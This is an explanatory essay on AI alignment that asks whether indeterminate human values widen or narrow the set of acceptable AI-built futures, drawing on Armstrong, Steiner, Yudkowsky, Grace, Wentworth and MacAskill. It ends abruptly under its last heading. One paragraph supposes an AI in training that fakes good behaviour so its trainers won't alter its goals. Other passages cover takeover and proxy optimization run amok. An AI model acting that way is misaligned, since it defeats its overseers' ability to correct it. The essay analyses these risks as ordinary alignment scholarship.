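# Whether indeterminate human values leave AI a large target of acceptable outcomes

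## What does it mean for values to be indeterminate?

AI alignment is the effort to build artificial intelligence that acts according to what people value. Much of the writing on it treats human values as exact, so that a designer's slight mistake about them would be disastrous if the AI were powerful enough. Some writers answer that human values are indeterminate, meaning that nothing fixes exactly what people value. They conclude that many different futures would be acceptable and that an AI need only reach one of them. Their opponents point out that a powerful AI would seek whichever future scores highest on its objective, rather than pick one at random. Such futures tend to be extreme, and it is least clear that anyone would find extreme futures acceptable. The two sides disagree about whether indeterminacy makes an AI more or less likely to produce an acceptable future.

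### The vocabulary

A value function, which economists call a utility function, assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The numbers don't have to measure anything in a person's head. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the example of a shopper who buys 3 apples and 4 oranges when 5 apples and 2 oranges would have cost no more. Any assignment of numbers that ranks the first bundle above the second fits that choice. Representing values this way assumes what decision theorists call completeness, which means that for every pair of outcomes, either one is better or the two are exactly equal.

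Expected utility extends the idea to gambles. It is the sum of the utilities of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a day with an umbrella has a utility of 6 whatever the weather, and a day without one has a utility of 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. With a 30% chance of rain, going without has an expected utility of 7, so it is better to leave the umbrella at home. With a 50% chance, going without has an expected utility of only 5, so it is better to take the umbrella.

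A maximizer is an agent that picks the option with the highest expected score on its objective. Navigation software behaves this way when it sends a driver down a farm track to save four seconds. So does the planner Wang describes in a self-driving car. Engineers combine safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy use into one weighted sum, and the planner picks the trajectory with the best score.

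A traveller who asks an assistant for the cheapest flight might end up spending two nights on an airport floor. This would be a small failure of alignment, because the assistant pursued price while the traveller cared about more than price. Price was a proxy, which is the objective an agent actually pursues, as distinct from what people value. Proxies are common in ordinary life. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* mentions test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare and citation counts for good research.

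Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it when someone optimizes the measure hard. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner imagines trainers who reward dolphins for each piece of rubbish they bring in, which teaches the dolphins to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces.

All of this fits together if human values are a value function that an AI's proxy can match or miss. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), drawing on work by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, traces the field's dominant approach to three assumptions: that preferences represent human values adequately, that rationality means maximizing the satisfaction of those preferences, and that fitting AI models to preference data is a sound way to make them safe. Indeterminacy is a problem for the first assumption, whether or not the other two hold.

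### One case: pleasure against wishes

How much does a life of pleasure count against a life in which one's wishes come true? The two do come apart. A novelist may want very much to finish a book that makes her miserable for six years. Stuart Armstrong, who works on how machines could learn human values, wrote the trade-off as a formula in *Very different very adequate outcomes*:

U(q) = q·U_p + (1 − q)·U_h

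Here U_p measures how well an outcome fulfils a person's preferences, U_h measures how much pleasure it contains, and q, between 0 and 1, is the weight on preferences. Armstrong considers values of q from 5% to 95%. The scores below for four possible futures are invented.

| Future | Pleasure | Wishes fulfilled | Score at q = 0.05 | Score at q = 0.5 | Score at q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
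| Calm | 9 | 4 | 8.75 | 6.5 | 4.25 |
| Striving | 5 | 7 | 5.1 | 6 | 6.9 |
| Balanced | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Grey | 3 | 2 | 2.95 | 2.5 | 2.05 |

The calm future is better than the striving one when q is below about 0.57 and worse when q is above that. Someone who cannot say which future is better may just be uncertain. In that case there is an exact q that is right for her, but she doesn't know it, just as there is an exact number of coins in a jar nobody has counted. Her values are indeterminate if there is no such number, and no fact, known or unknown, settles how the two futures compare.

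Philosophers worked out this distinction in the study of vague words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese. She calculates his body mass index, and when that is borderline, she tries a weight-for-height chart. If some further method would settle the matter, she merely lacks information, but if no possible method would, the concept of obesity is itself unclear. The same is true of the maximum height of a short man. The encyclopedia adds that such cases should be most common in unfamiliar situations, because people leave their criteria undeveloped where they have never needed a decision. A future built by a powerful AI would be extremely unfamiliar, so many such cases should arise there.

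Wang uses the small improvement test to tell whether two options are incomparable or merely tied. Suppose the pleasure in the calm future rises from 9 to 9.1. If the two futures had been exactly equal, the chooser would now prefer the calm one. If the chooser still has no preference, the futures were not equal. But someone who merely didn't know the right q might respond the same way, so the test rules out ties but not uncertainty. To address uncertainty, Wang turns to Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Even if he knew exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how miserable his mother would be, the choice would still be hard, and more facts about the consequences would not help.

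Most philosophers who work on such choices agree with Wang about the student, but a minority called epistemicists do not. Epistemicists hold that all vagueness is ignorance, so there is an exact day on which a person stops being a child, even though nobody can find out which. If they are right, indeterminate values are a kind of uncertain values, and there is a true q. An older worry is that we may conclude too soon that a question has no answer. For example, anatomists can find where a snake's tail begins by following the ribs, though the question sounds unanswerable.

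In the comments on Armstrong's post, one commenter argued that if moving q from 1 to 5% halves the fulfilment of preferences, and U_p turns out to be the correct utility function, then the move is as bad as a 50% risk of losing the whole future. Armstrong replied that he found talk of the "correct" function hard to parse, since people are underdefined systems and "there is no specific value of q that is 'true'". The commenter's reasoning holds if q has a true value that we don't know. We could then calculate an expected loss, which might justify a great deal of delay and research to find q first. If q has no true value, we can't calculate that kind of loss, and research can't find the value.

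Ordinary preference data would not show which of them was right. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that developers collect this data by asking people to choose between two alternatives, without letting them answer that the two are incomparable. A forced choice between the calm and the striving future is therefore recorded like any other preference, and forced choices can make a fully rational person look irrational.

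Disagreement is also distinct from indeterminacy. If one person gives wishes a weight of exactly 0.2 and her neighbour gives them exactly 0.9, neither has indeterminate values, but they will still disagree about the future. Vinding (2018), in *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, thinks this is the usual situation in ethics, where large numbers of people hold opposing views with opposite practical implications, and he denies that fuzziness has anything to do with it. He identifies a further problem, which is that people's present preferences leave their future choices open. Conversely, a castaway could have indeterminate values with nobody to disagree with. Current training methods tend to overlook both disagreement and indeterminacy, since, according to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, they treat preferences as homogeneous and static.

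### Precisifications and the acceptable region

Even if no single value function is the right one, we can still say a good deal about which ones are wrong. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, the philosopher Kit Fine observed that making a vague sentence more precise should preserve any truth or falsity it already had. But a borderline sentence can become either true or false when made more precise, so Fine concluded that it was neither to begin with.

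Applied to values, a precisification is one exact value function that agrees with everything the indeterminate values do settle. U(0.2) and U(0.8) are both candidates, but U(0) is not if people definitely care at least a little about having their wishes fulfilled, because it gives wishes no weight. Some comparisons come out the same on every precisification. For example, the grey future scores below the other three at every q, so it is definitely worse than they are. Indeterminate values can therefore still rule out a great many futures.

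The range of precisifications (ways of making a vague term precise) also has vague boundaries. A commenter asked Armstrong why 5% was not already too close to 0, and Armstrong conceded that he was being handwavy. This is generally true of vague terms. For example, twilight is the borderline between day and night, but nobody can name the minute at which it begins.

The acceptable region is the set of outcomes that are good enough. Suppose an outcome is good enough if it scores at least 6. The balanced future then qualifies at every value of q, and the grey future never does. The calm future qualifies only when q is 0.6 or less, so it belongs in the region under a permissive standard, which requires an outcome to pass on at least one precisification, but not under a strict standard, which requires it to pass on all of them.

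### Steiner's case against true values

In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of five posts ending with *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner argues that talk of an AI "missing" human values usually assumes there is a true value function for it to miss. He denies that there is one.

His reason is that people are physical systems whose brains contain no list of outcomes with numbers beside them. Saying what a person values therefore means building a model of that person, which requires choices. The modeler must decide which atoms belong to the person and which to her surroundings, which statement counts when she says one thing in the morning and another at night, and how her preferences extend to situations she has never met. One model of the novelist treats her resolution to finish the book as her real desire and her afternoons on the sofa as weakness of will, and it yields a high q. Another treats the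 afternoons on the sofa as what she really wants. Steiner supposes that an observer who knows the exact state of his brain could still draw different inferences about what he wants. In that case, he argues, the rival models can all be acceptable models of the same physical system, so one should not assign each a probability of being the single true one.

A related theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that every reward function is compatible with every policy. A person's policy, π, is what they would do in every situation. An observer who knows π perfectly may want to split it into a reward function R (what the person wants) and a planner p (how wants turn into actions, biases included), such that p(R) = π. Any R will work, because one can define a planner that ignores R and outputs π.

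Preferring simpler accounts does not rule out such silly answers. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some of the simplest ways to split the novelist's behaviour into wants and biases are absurd. In one, she wants nothing and acts by reflex. In another, she wants exactly whatever she happens to do at each moment. Any sensible account of her wants and biases also has a reversed version, in which every want is flipped and she plans to get the opposite of what she wants. The reversed version predicts the same behaviour and is about as simple. To choose among the accounts, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and no observation supplies these.

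Assuming that people plan perfectly does not close the gap either. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the family of rewards that fit the same behaviour as a reward r:

r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + β·Σ h(s′)·p(s′|s,a) − h(s)

In this formula, s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, p(s′|s,a) is the probability of reaching it, and β is the discount factor for future rewards. h can be any function. It adds a bonus when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves, so the best plan is the same for every h, and an observer who watches the plan cannot recover h.

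### The reply

A reader who commented on Steiner's opening post objected that every choice on the list concerns inference. The right model of a person could exist, he argued, even if it were very hard to find or even define. He suspected that Steiner was calling the usual picture false after showing only that it was difficult to use. Steiner agreed that he needed to make his claim clearer. He said his main target was the naive picture in which humans have a utility function against which one can check the AI's results, and he wanted to know how to talk about misalignment without such a standard.

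The objection succeeds against the theorems. Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour cannot single out one decomposition of the policy, which is what we would expect if a true decomposition existed but stayed hidden. Their abstract mentions a "true decomposition", but their argument uses a "reasonable" one, meaning one that fits human judgements about rationality. This leaves open whether anything further makes that decomposition true.

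That objection does less damage to the argument from the exact state of the brain. If an observer has every physical fact about a person and two models still fit, only something beyond those facts could make one of them right. It might be a moral fact or a privileged rule of interpretation. The obvious candidate for such a rule is the person's own view of how others should interpret her, and Steiner himself wants an AI to learn how people wish to be modelled. But people's views about this are not very steady. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which the order of questions changed how people reported their own values, and in which people reversed their judgement of what was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. A defender of true values can call these shifts mistakes, but to say which answer was the mistake, she needs a standard for reading people correctly, which is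 what the two sides are arguing about. A true q could still exist, in the way that the epistemicist's exact last day of childhood could exist. That position is coherent, but most philosophers find it hard to believe.

Another commenter thought the whole problem was overblown. They argued that if people prefer apples in one environment and Doritos in another, an AI can check which environment they are in, provided they have coherent preferences within each environment and about which environment to live in. This is a fair point about variation, since a preference can change with circumstances and still be exact. Steiner replied that people are not coherent even within a single environment. Building a large value function out of small local ones doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone still has to infer what people want in each local case from a physical system that does not always act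 as if it wanted anything.

Some philosophers reach the same conclusion from the nature of values, without appealing to physics. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, relies on Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. On this view, better data about the novelist would never produce a correct q, because "there is no right weighting to know". Spizzirri sees this as a problem for any attempt to write human values down as a fixed formal object. Steiner is more optimistic. He argues that if there are no true values, an AI does not have to hit them and only needs to land somewhere in the "fuzzy blob" of values that one could reasonably ascribe to people.

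## Why would indeterminate values make alignment easier?

Steiner's optimism is a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky claims that the future will hold almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by something that has inherited human values reliably and in detail. These values include what he calls metamorals, roughly the standards people use to revise their morals.

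Yudkowsky's examples each take a mind with nearly all human values and remove one. Without boredom, the mind might find a single excellent experience and replay it forever. If it valued the feelings people enjoy but not what those feelings are about, it would feel that it had helped a friend or found the perfect lover without having done either. If it valued everything except conscious experience, it would make real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them, though he isn't sure that such a mind is possible. He thinks more than one omission would be fatal, though not every one.

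Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent machine that didn't want novelty for its own sake would have no reason to acquire that desire, because the standard by which its absence is a mistake exists only in human brains. The desire is a peculiarity of human evolution. Boredom looks universal only because every agent has to explore for a while to find good options. An efficient agent explores for as long as that is useful and then repeats the best option it has found.

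Even so, Yudkowsky thinks good futures can differ enormously as long as they keep certain essentials. He would welcome a galactic civilization of beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to empathize with, and he expects something like it if things go well.

It takes a further argument to show that a future nobody steered towards human values would be almost worthless. The simplest is that a decent world needs matter and energy, and most other goals are better served by using them for something else. An AI that wanted only paperclips, for example, would treat a city mainly as a supply of metal. Many readers also concluded from Yudkowsky's essay that an AI with slightly wrong values would be nearly as bad as the paperclip maker. The optimists reject this broader conclusion.

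### The argument in steps

Nobody seems to have written out the optimistic reply in full, but Armstrong's and Steiner's versions of it come to roughly this:

1. Human values are indeterminate, so many precisifications fit them equally well.
2. A future is acceptable if it is good enough on at least one precisification.
3. The futures that pass this test differ greatly from one another, so the acceptable region is large.
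4. An AI that has learned human values only roughly will still aim for, and reach, some future in that region.
5. Therefore an AI can produce an acceptable future without having learned human values exactly.

Indeterminacy alone doesn't make any outcome acceptable. Someone who cannot say which of two hotels is worse may still refuse to stay in either. The argument needs Premise 2, which adopts the permissive standard, to get from a lack of facts about what people value to a range of futures they should be content with. Premise 4 is about the AI, so no theory of human values could establish it.

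### Armstrong's range of weights

Armstrong imagines an AI that maximizes U(q), his weighted sum of preference satisfaction (U_p) and pleasure (U_h), where q is the weight on preferences. With q at 5%, people are generally happy, and the AI follows their preferences wherever this doesn't make them unhappy, so they might be content but have given up mountaineering. With q at 95%, the AI carries out any preference that doesn't cause huge amounts of misery, so people might go mountaineering even though they get frostbite.

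Such differences could become vast over the whole future of the universe, but Armstrong argues that none of these futures is really bad. People would have opinions about where q should lie, but few would risk the survival of the universe to move it within the range.

Armstrong thinks both ends of the range are dangerous. As q approaches 0, people are happy, but none of their preferences count and they no longer matter as agents, which he calls a clear disaster. As q approaches 1, people might get everything they choose and be miserable all the time. Their only protection is that most people prefer not to be miserable. This can fail, as in some forms of depression Armstrong mentions, where a person is unhappy but unwilling to choose anything else.

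All of this assumes that pleasure and preferences conflict. If a harmless pill could make people happy whatever else they did, the AI could hand it out, follow everyone's preferences, and ignore q. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) expect the conflict to grow. They note that rival theories of well-being have similar practical implications today, because money, education and health are useful on nearly all of them. A civilization that could design new kinds of beings might fill the universe with creatures who are blissful but have no friends and know nothing, or with creatures who get everything they want but feel very little. The outcomes at q = 5% and q = 95% would then differ much more than present experience suggests.

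The commenter who compared a low q to a 50% risk of losing the whole future was asking how large the loss would be. Suppose the best possible future scores 100 under U_p and extinction scores 0. If a low q leads to a future that scores 50, that future is exactly as good under U_p as a coin toss between the best future and extinction, and hardly anyone would call that coin toss adequate.

Even if no value of q is the true one, as Armstrong replies, the precisifications could be close together or far apart. He could also object that U_p on its own is the case q = 1, which he excludes as too extreme. The commenter can respond by using q = 0.95, which Armstrong accepts. Of the four invented futures in the table above, the calm future is the best at q = 0.05. At q = 0.95 it scores 4.25, while the balanced future scores 7. An AI that used q = 0.05 would therefore give up about 39% of the score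 available at q = 0.95, a weighting Armstrong considers reasonable. The size of this loss depends on the invented numbers, and Armstrong offers no estimate of his own.

### How good is good enough?

Moorhouse and MacAskill use the same kind of gamble to define value. They count the best future as more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the best future and near-term extinction is better than getting the other for certain. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible future, which they define as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They conclude that only a narrow range of futures is likely to qualify.

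They admit that this is not intuitively obvious. If they are right, we should prefer a 60–40 gamble between the best future and extinction to a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. Someone who would refuse the gamble is in effect judging that those futures have most of the value of the best one.

Armstrong's standard is much lower. He counts a future as adequate if it avoids disaster and is clearly better than what an AI would produce by maximizing a random utility function. A future could easily meet that standard and still have only a tenth of the value Moorhouse and MacAskill think possible. The two claims are compatible because the target of adequate futures can be large even if few futures achieve most of the possible value.

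The two accounts also combine the parts of a good future differently. Armstrong's formula adds them, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of another. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest multiplying them. If a future scores 90% on each of ten factors, its average is 90%, but the product is 35%. If any factor is zero, the product is zero. Yudkowsky's examples follow a similar pattern, such as a future that loses almost all its value because its inhabitants cannot feel boredom.

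When commenters pressed him, Armstrong moved partway towards this view. He observed that people mind losing something they care about much more than they enjoy gaining something, and suggested that a smooth minimum, which stays close to the lowest score, might represent their values better than a weighted sum. With an ordinary minimum, the calm future, which scores 9 for pleasure and 4 for wishes, would score 4 overall, and no amount of extra pleasure would raise it.

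Armstrong and Yudkowsky therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both think it would be disastrous to give some human values no weight at all. Armstrong's future at q = 0, in which people are happy but nothing they want matters, resembles Yudkowsky's example of a mind that feels it has friends but has none. The wide range that Armstrong describes exists only if the AI's values already include every component of human value. That range offers some reassurance if an AI gives pleasure too much weight, but not if it leaves out a component entirely, such as the human dislike of boredom.

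U_p is indeterminate as well as the weight. Another commenter pointed out that many functions have an equally good claim to be U_p, because they extend people's present behaviour to unfamiliar situations equally well. For example, nobody has ever repeated a perfect experience for a billion years, so one extension of our preferences might treat the repetition as a horror and another might treat it as a pleasure. If both fit everything that people's values settle, then the future Yudkowsky fears is ideal under one precisification. An optimist would have to show that human values do settle the matter, which is plausible for boredom but harder to show for every such case.

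### Steiner's blob

Steiner reaches a similar conclusion without using a utility function. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, he uses "Absolute Goodhart" for the view that human values are a nearly infinitely small target. On this view, an AI that optimizes even a very good proxy will probably drive the world to a state where the proxy and the true values diverge, so teaching an AI human values seems doomed.

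He proposes replacing it with what he calls Relative Goodhart. Since there are no true values, we can only compare one set of inferred values with another. The theoretical arguments still hold, but they now show that hard optimization makes different sets of inferred values diverge. An AI can then succeed by landing anywhere in the fuzzy range of inferred human values.

Without true values as a standard, Steiner judges failure largely by people's preferences about how others should interpret them. Suppose an AI decides that the novelist's afternoons on the sofa show what she really wants, and it cancels her book contract. Her behaviour may well fit this interpretation, but the AI has still gone wrong if she objects to being understood that way. It also goes wrong if it settles a disagreement between two models of her by a method she dislikes.

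Steiner adds a third way to fail, which limits how far the blob extends. An AI could push the world into a state so strange that it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences. He thinks the states where models of our preferences start to disagree lead to "the entire notion of human preferences breaking down", which he considers bad, and he denies that some indescribable heaven is hidden among them. He therefore treats disagreement among the models in strange enough circumstances as a reason to stay away, and doesn't take indeterminacy as permission to do anything that some model of us would approve of.

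One reader objected that every option may be unfamiliar, because the future will differ from the past, especially if we want AI to invent new technologies. Steiner acknowledges that avoiding unfamiliar states would be a serious drawback "if we want to make renovations to the galaxy". A cautious AI might stay inside the blob by leaving most things as they are.

He also has no method for getting an AI there. The problems he lists as unsolved include how an AI could find models of people as agents within its larger model of the world, and how it should turn inferred values into plans. He calls a working solution the biggest unsolved problem. His argument removes one reason for thinking the task impossible, but it leaves premise 4 with little support.

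### A utopia that is not the best one

Katja Grace, who researches the likely course and effects of AI, questions fragility for a different reason. She suspects that the argument relies on a few examples in which somebody writes down human values and leaves one out entirely. She thinks an AI that learned values from data would probably make smaller mistakes, much as an AI that learned to draw faces from data is unlikely to leave out the nostrils. We might recognize the future it produced as a "wondrous utopia", though not the best one we could have designed after thousands of years of thought.

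Grace's point does not depend on indeterminacy. She could be right even if there were one true value function, provided that futures near its maximum were still very good. Someone who knows exactly how he likes his soup may still be happy with fifty other soups. It is also possible to have no idea which soup you like best and still find most of them disgusting. So if the target is large, the reason may be that people are fairly easy to please, or it may be that their values are indeterminate.

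Grace also thinks the fragility argument assumes a sudden takeover, after which the AI's values stay fixed forever. If AI instead becomes a growing part of the world's systems, people can keep correcting it, and the outcome depends on whether their corrections keep up with its influence. She points out that corporations, political processes and eccentric individuals already have aims that differ from most people's, and that laws and social pressures restrain them.

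One commenter answered that these restraints work because existing agents have roughly similar power. No government has eliminated dissent, and no army has ended terrorism. An AI more powerful than most other actors combined would face much weaker restraints, even if it became powerful slowly. Another commenter worried that advanced AI might be the last good chance to get values right, so a future that fell somewhat short could stay that way.

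The most serious objection to Grace is to the assumption that the AI would be only slightly misaligned. Suppose an AI in training has its own goals and behaves well so that its trainers won't change it. Its good behaviour no longer depends on what those goals are, so training no longer keeps them close to human ones, and they could be completely different. A large acceptable region would not help much then, because it would still be a tiny part of everything an AI might want.

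### What "wide" means

Grace's near-utopia and the fuzzy blob both rely on the idea that an AI's values might be close to ours. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied to Grace that we can't take this closeness for granted. An AI may represent two things as nearly identical when people consider them completely different, or the reverse. For example, 10 mg and 100 mg differ by a single character on a prescription, but confusing them might kill a patient.

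For Wentworth, the fragility argument is that nobody knows which measure of distance from the right values matters or how to write it down, not that any distance at all is fatal. Values may be quite robust when we measure closeness by human concepts, but he argues that they are fragile on many mathematically simple measures.

Another commenter replied that nobody has to write the measure down because machine learning is good at learning such things from examples. Wentworth answered that a system can become very good at predicting images without grouping them as people do. He accepted that a vision model with rich enough data would learn roughly the human concept of a tree, but he didn't expect the same of values.

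The two also had different aims. The commenter was forecasting what would probably happen, while Wentworth wanted something people could verify beforehand. He compared the task to designing the world's largest bridge. An engineer would not approve the design just because earlier bridges had stayed up, but a forecaster could still count their record as evidence.

Wentworth also sketched a toy model of how value can be robust and fragile at once. Let w* be the best state of the world according to a value function u. Near w*, the value of another state w is approximately

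u(w) ≈ u(w*) + ½·(w − w*)ᵀ·H·(w − w*)

H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of u. There is no first-order term because the slope at a maximum is zero. The eigenvectors of H are separate directions in which the world could change, and the eigenvalue for each direction measures how much u curves there. The world can change a good deal in a direction whose eigenvalue is near zero without lowering u much, but if the eigenvalue is large in magnitude, even a small change lowers u a lot.

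To see this with numbers, suppose that only two things about the future can vary. Let x be the style of music people make and y the amount of novelty in their lives, both measured from the ideal, and let

u = 100 − 0.01x² − 25y²

A change of 2 units in music lowers the score by 0.04, while the same change in novelty lowers it by 100, to zero. If outcomes scoring at least 75 are good enough, the acceptable region is an ellipse that extends 50 units either way in music but only 1 unit either way in novelty. Yudkowsky's alien civilization with its incomprehensible pleasures lies far out along a direction like music, whereas his mind without boredom has moved along a direction like novelty.

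Wentworth adds that the danger depends on what the AI can change. An error in its objective does little harm if the AI can affect only the music, but if it can also affect novelty, an error that shifts its preferred outcome by 2 units of novelty is catastrophic. Wentworth admits that the model has a very long list of problems. One is that it describes only states near the best one, and a powerful AI might move far from there.

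The ellipse also illustrates his point about distance. If we measure novelty in units one-fiftieth the size, the ellipse becomes a circle with a radius of 50, although it contains the same futures. Whether the region looks broad or dangerously thin depends on the units, so we learn nothing just from calling it wide. We need to compare the size of the AI's likely errors in each direction with the room available there, and nobody in the exchange had figures for this.

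A direction in which value hardly changes also differs from one in which values are indeterminate. In the example, people's values settle that two nearby styles of music are almost equally good, but they don't settle this about the calm future and the striving one. Each precisification has its own best future and its own list of changes that would ruin it. The large-target argument works only if the best future on one precisification is tolerable on the others, or if there is a reason why that doesn't matter. The permissive standard supplies such a reason only if we already have grounds for accepting it.

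### Size and aim

Even a small target is easy to hit if one aims well enough. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone. In his review, William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-wrote *No Easy Eutopia*, objected to the familiar argument that AI will probably be misaligned because good goals are a tiny fraction of possible goals. He wrote that he would miss a target if he fired a gun in most directions, but that this is little evidence of his chances when he aims at it.

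Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) makes the same point about aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but such machines are common because engineers set out to build them. MacAskill argues that AI developers, unlike evolution, will be trying to produce goals that hold up in unfamiliar situations.

A critic replied to MacAskill that the available methods can't reach the target, however large it is. The critic saw two ways to give an AI human values: write them down formally, which philosophers have attempted for millennia with modest success, or make the AI want to work out what people value. The critic argued that developers don't know of a training objective that would produce this motive. Training an AI to imitate human behaviour wouldn't do it, in the critic's view, because behaviour is the product of inconsistent drives that the AI would have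 to untangle. The critic also thought that training tends to make systems more capable whatever their purpose, while nothing comparable pushes them towards kindness or humour.

Indeterminacy partly addresses the critic's objection. If many formal descriptions of human values would be acceptable, writing one down is less hopeless than the philosophers' record suggests. Likewise, if there are several acceptable ways to untangle human drives, the AI doesn't have to find a unique one. But the critic's main complaint is that nobody knows how to make an AI care about any acceptable set of values, and having more of them to choose from doesn't solve that problem.

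A little arithmetic shows how size and aim combine. Suppose that shots scatter around the centre of a circular target in a bell curve, with spread σ in each direction, and that the target has radius r. Then

P(hit) = 1 − e^(−r²/2σ²)

With a spread of 1 and a radius of 0.1, the chance of a hit is about 0.5%. Doubling the radius raises it to 2%. Making the radius ten times as large raises it to 39%, and so does keeping the original radius and cutting the spread to a tenth. Someone who believes values are indeterminate claims that the radius, r, is larger than people thought, while MacAskill claims that the spread, σ, may be small. Neither helps much if the aim is centered on the wrong point. If it is centered 5 units from the target, with a spread of 0.1, even a target of radius 1 is practically impossible to hit. The musket reply is closer to this last case, since on that view current training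 methods don't aim at human values at all.

Another critic conceded to MacAskill that the vastness of the space of possible values is a poor argument by itself, and thought it becomes a good one only when combined with the claim that training pushes weakly towards the right goals. Both sides can therefore accept that the size of the target doesn't settle the odds. MacAskill, for example, thinks the target for a mostly great future is narrow, yet he is fairly optimistic about avoiding AI takeover. Replying to Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, beneath *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1–10%, depending on what one counts. He added that he expects humanity to make a mess of the future even if alignment goes well.

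Bensinger also accepts an approximation, and wants a superintelligent AI to do what people would want, "or something sufficiently close". He worries that AIs find new options as they become more capable, so goals that led to acceptable results with a few options may not do so with many. The assistant that cared only about price could at worst book the most uncomfortable cheap flight on sale, but if it ran the airline, it could remove the seats to lower the price.

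## Does indeterminacy widen the acceptable region or narrow it?

Indeterminacy can widen or narrow the acceptable region, depending on the standard. Under the permissive standard, an outcome only has to be acceptable on one precisification, so adding another can enlarge the region but never shrink it. Under the strict standard, an outcome has to be acceptable on all of them, so adding another can shrink the region but never enlarge it. Suppose someone who believed in one exact value function comes to think that nine others fit people's values equally well. Her target has probably grown under the permissive standard and shrunk under the strict one.

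### An illustration

The numbers here are invented, but they give an idea of how large the difference can be. Let n precisifications each give every possible future a score between 0 and 1. All scores are equally likely, and a future's score on one precisification tells us nothing about its score on another. A future is good enough on a precisification if it scores at least t, the threshold. The shares of futures that pass are then

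strict share = (1 − t)ⁿ

permissive share = 1 − tⁿ

A future passes on any one precisification with probability 1 − t. The strict standard requires it to pass on all n, which has probability (1 − t)ⁿ. It fails the permissive standard only if it scores below t on all n, so it meets that standard with probability 1 − tⁿ. With three precisifications, the shares are as follows.

| Threshold | One exact value function | Strict standard | Permissive standard |
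|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 72.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.1% | 27.1% |

At a threshold of 0.9, one future in a thousand passes the strict standard. More than a quarter pass the permissive standard, but no more than 30% ever could, because three sets that each contain a tenth of the futures can cover at most three-tenths of them. At a threshold of 0.1, most futures pass either standard, and most would also pass if values were exact. These figures are shares of possible futures, and they would be an AI's chances of success only if it picked a future at random.

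The assumption that the scores are independent exaggerates the gap. Real precisifications have a lot in common, since each is consistent with everything that people's values do settle. Suppose the three precisifications give identical scores to half of all futures and independent scores to the rest. At a threshold of 0.9, the strict share rises from 0.1% to about 5%, and the permissive share falls from 27.1% to about 19%. If the scores are identical for nine futures in ten, the shares are about 9% and 11.7%. If they are identical for all futures, there is no indeterminacy and both shares are 10%.

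Precisifications can also be opposed. If there are two, and every future that scores s on one scores 1 − s on the other, then at a threshold of 0.9 the permissive standard admits 20% of futures and the strict standard admits none.

Armstrong's weighted sum of pleasure and preferences has infinitely many precisifications, one for each weight q, but we can test a future against all of them by checking only the two ends of the range, 5% and 95%. A future's score changes linearly with q, so its best and worst scores are always at those ends. Of the four invented futures in the earlier table, the calm, striving and balanced ones each score at least 6 at one or both ends, so they pass the permissive standard. Only the balanced one scores at least 6 at both ends and passes the strict standard. If we raise the threshold to 8, the calm future still passes the permissive standard, but no future passes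 the strict one.

### The case for the strict standard

The strict standard follows from supervaluationism, a theory of truth for vague language that Fine defended in 1975. On this theory, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every way of making it completely precise, false if it is false on every way, and otherwise neither. So "this future is good enough" is true only if the future is good enough on every way of making the sentence completely precise. Someone who wants an honest assurance that an AI will produce a good enough future is therefore asking for the strict standard.

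Fine argues that giving borderline sentences a third value, "indefinite", does not let us work out the value of longer sentences from the values of their parts. Imagine a blob on the border between pink and red that is also a borderline case of being small. "The blob is pink and small" is indefinite, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because nothing in that range of colours can be both. Each sentence joins two indefinite parts, so the values of the parts cannot explain the difference. We have to look at how the words could become precise together, since any line between pink and red that makes the blob pink also makes it not red.

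The same thing happens with values. At a threshold of 6, the calm future is good enough when q is 0.6 or less, and the striving future is good enough when q is 0.5 or more. Neither is good enough on every precisification, but every q falls into at least one of those ranges. So it is definitely true that at least one of the futures is good enough, even though there is no fact about which.

Supervaluationism awkwardly makes the sentence "there is an exact right weight on people's wishes" true, because each precisification has such a weight, even though no single weight is right on all of them. An AI designer who took the sentence literally might spend years trying to find the weight.

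Supervaluationism doesn't by itself favour acting on the strict standard. It sorts futures into those that are definitely good enough, those that are definitely not, and those in between. The strict standard accepts only futures that are definitely good enough, while the permissive standard also accepts those in between. Supervaluationism is a theory of truth, so it doesn't settle which standard to act on.

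### The case for the permissive standard

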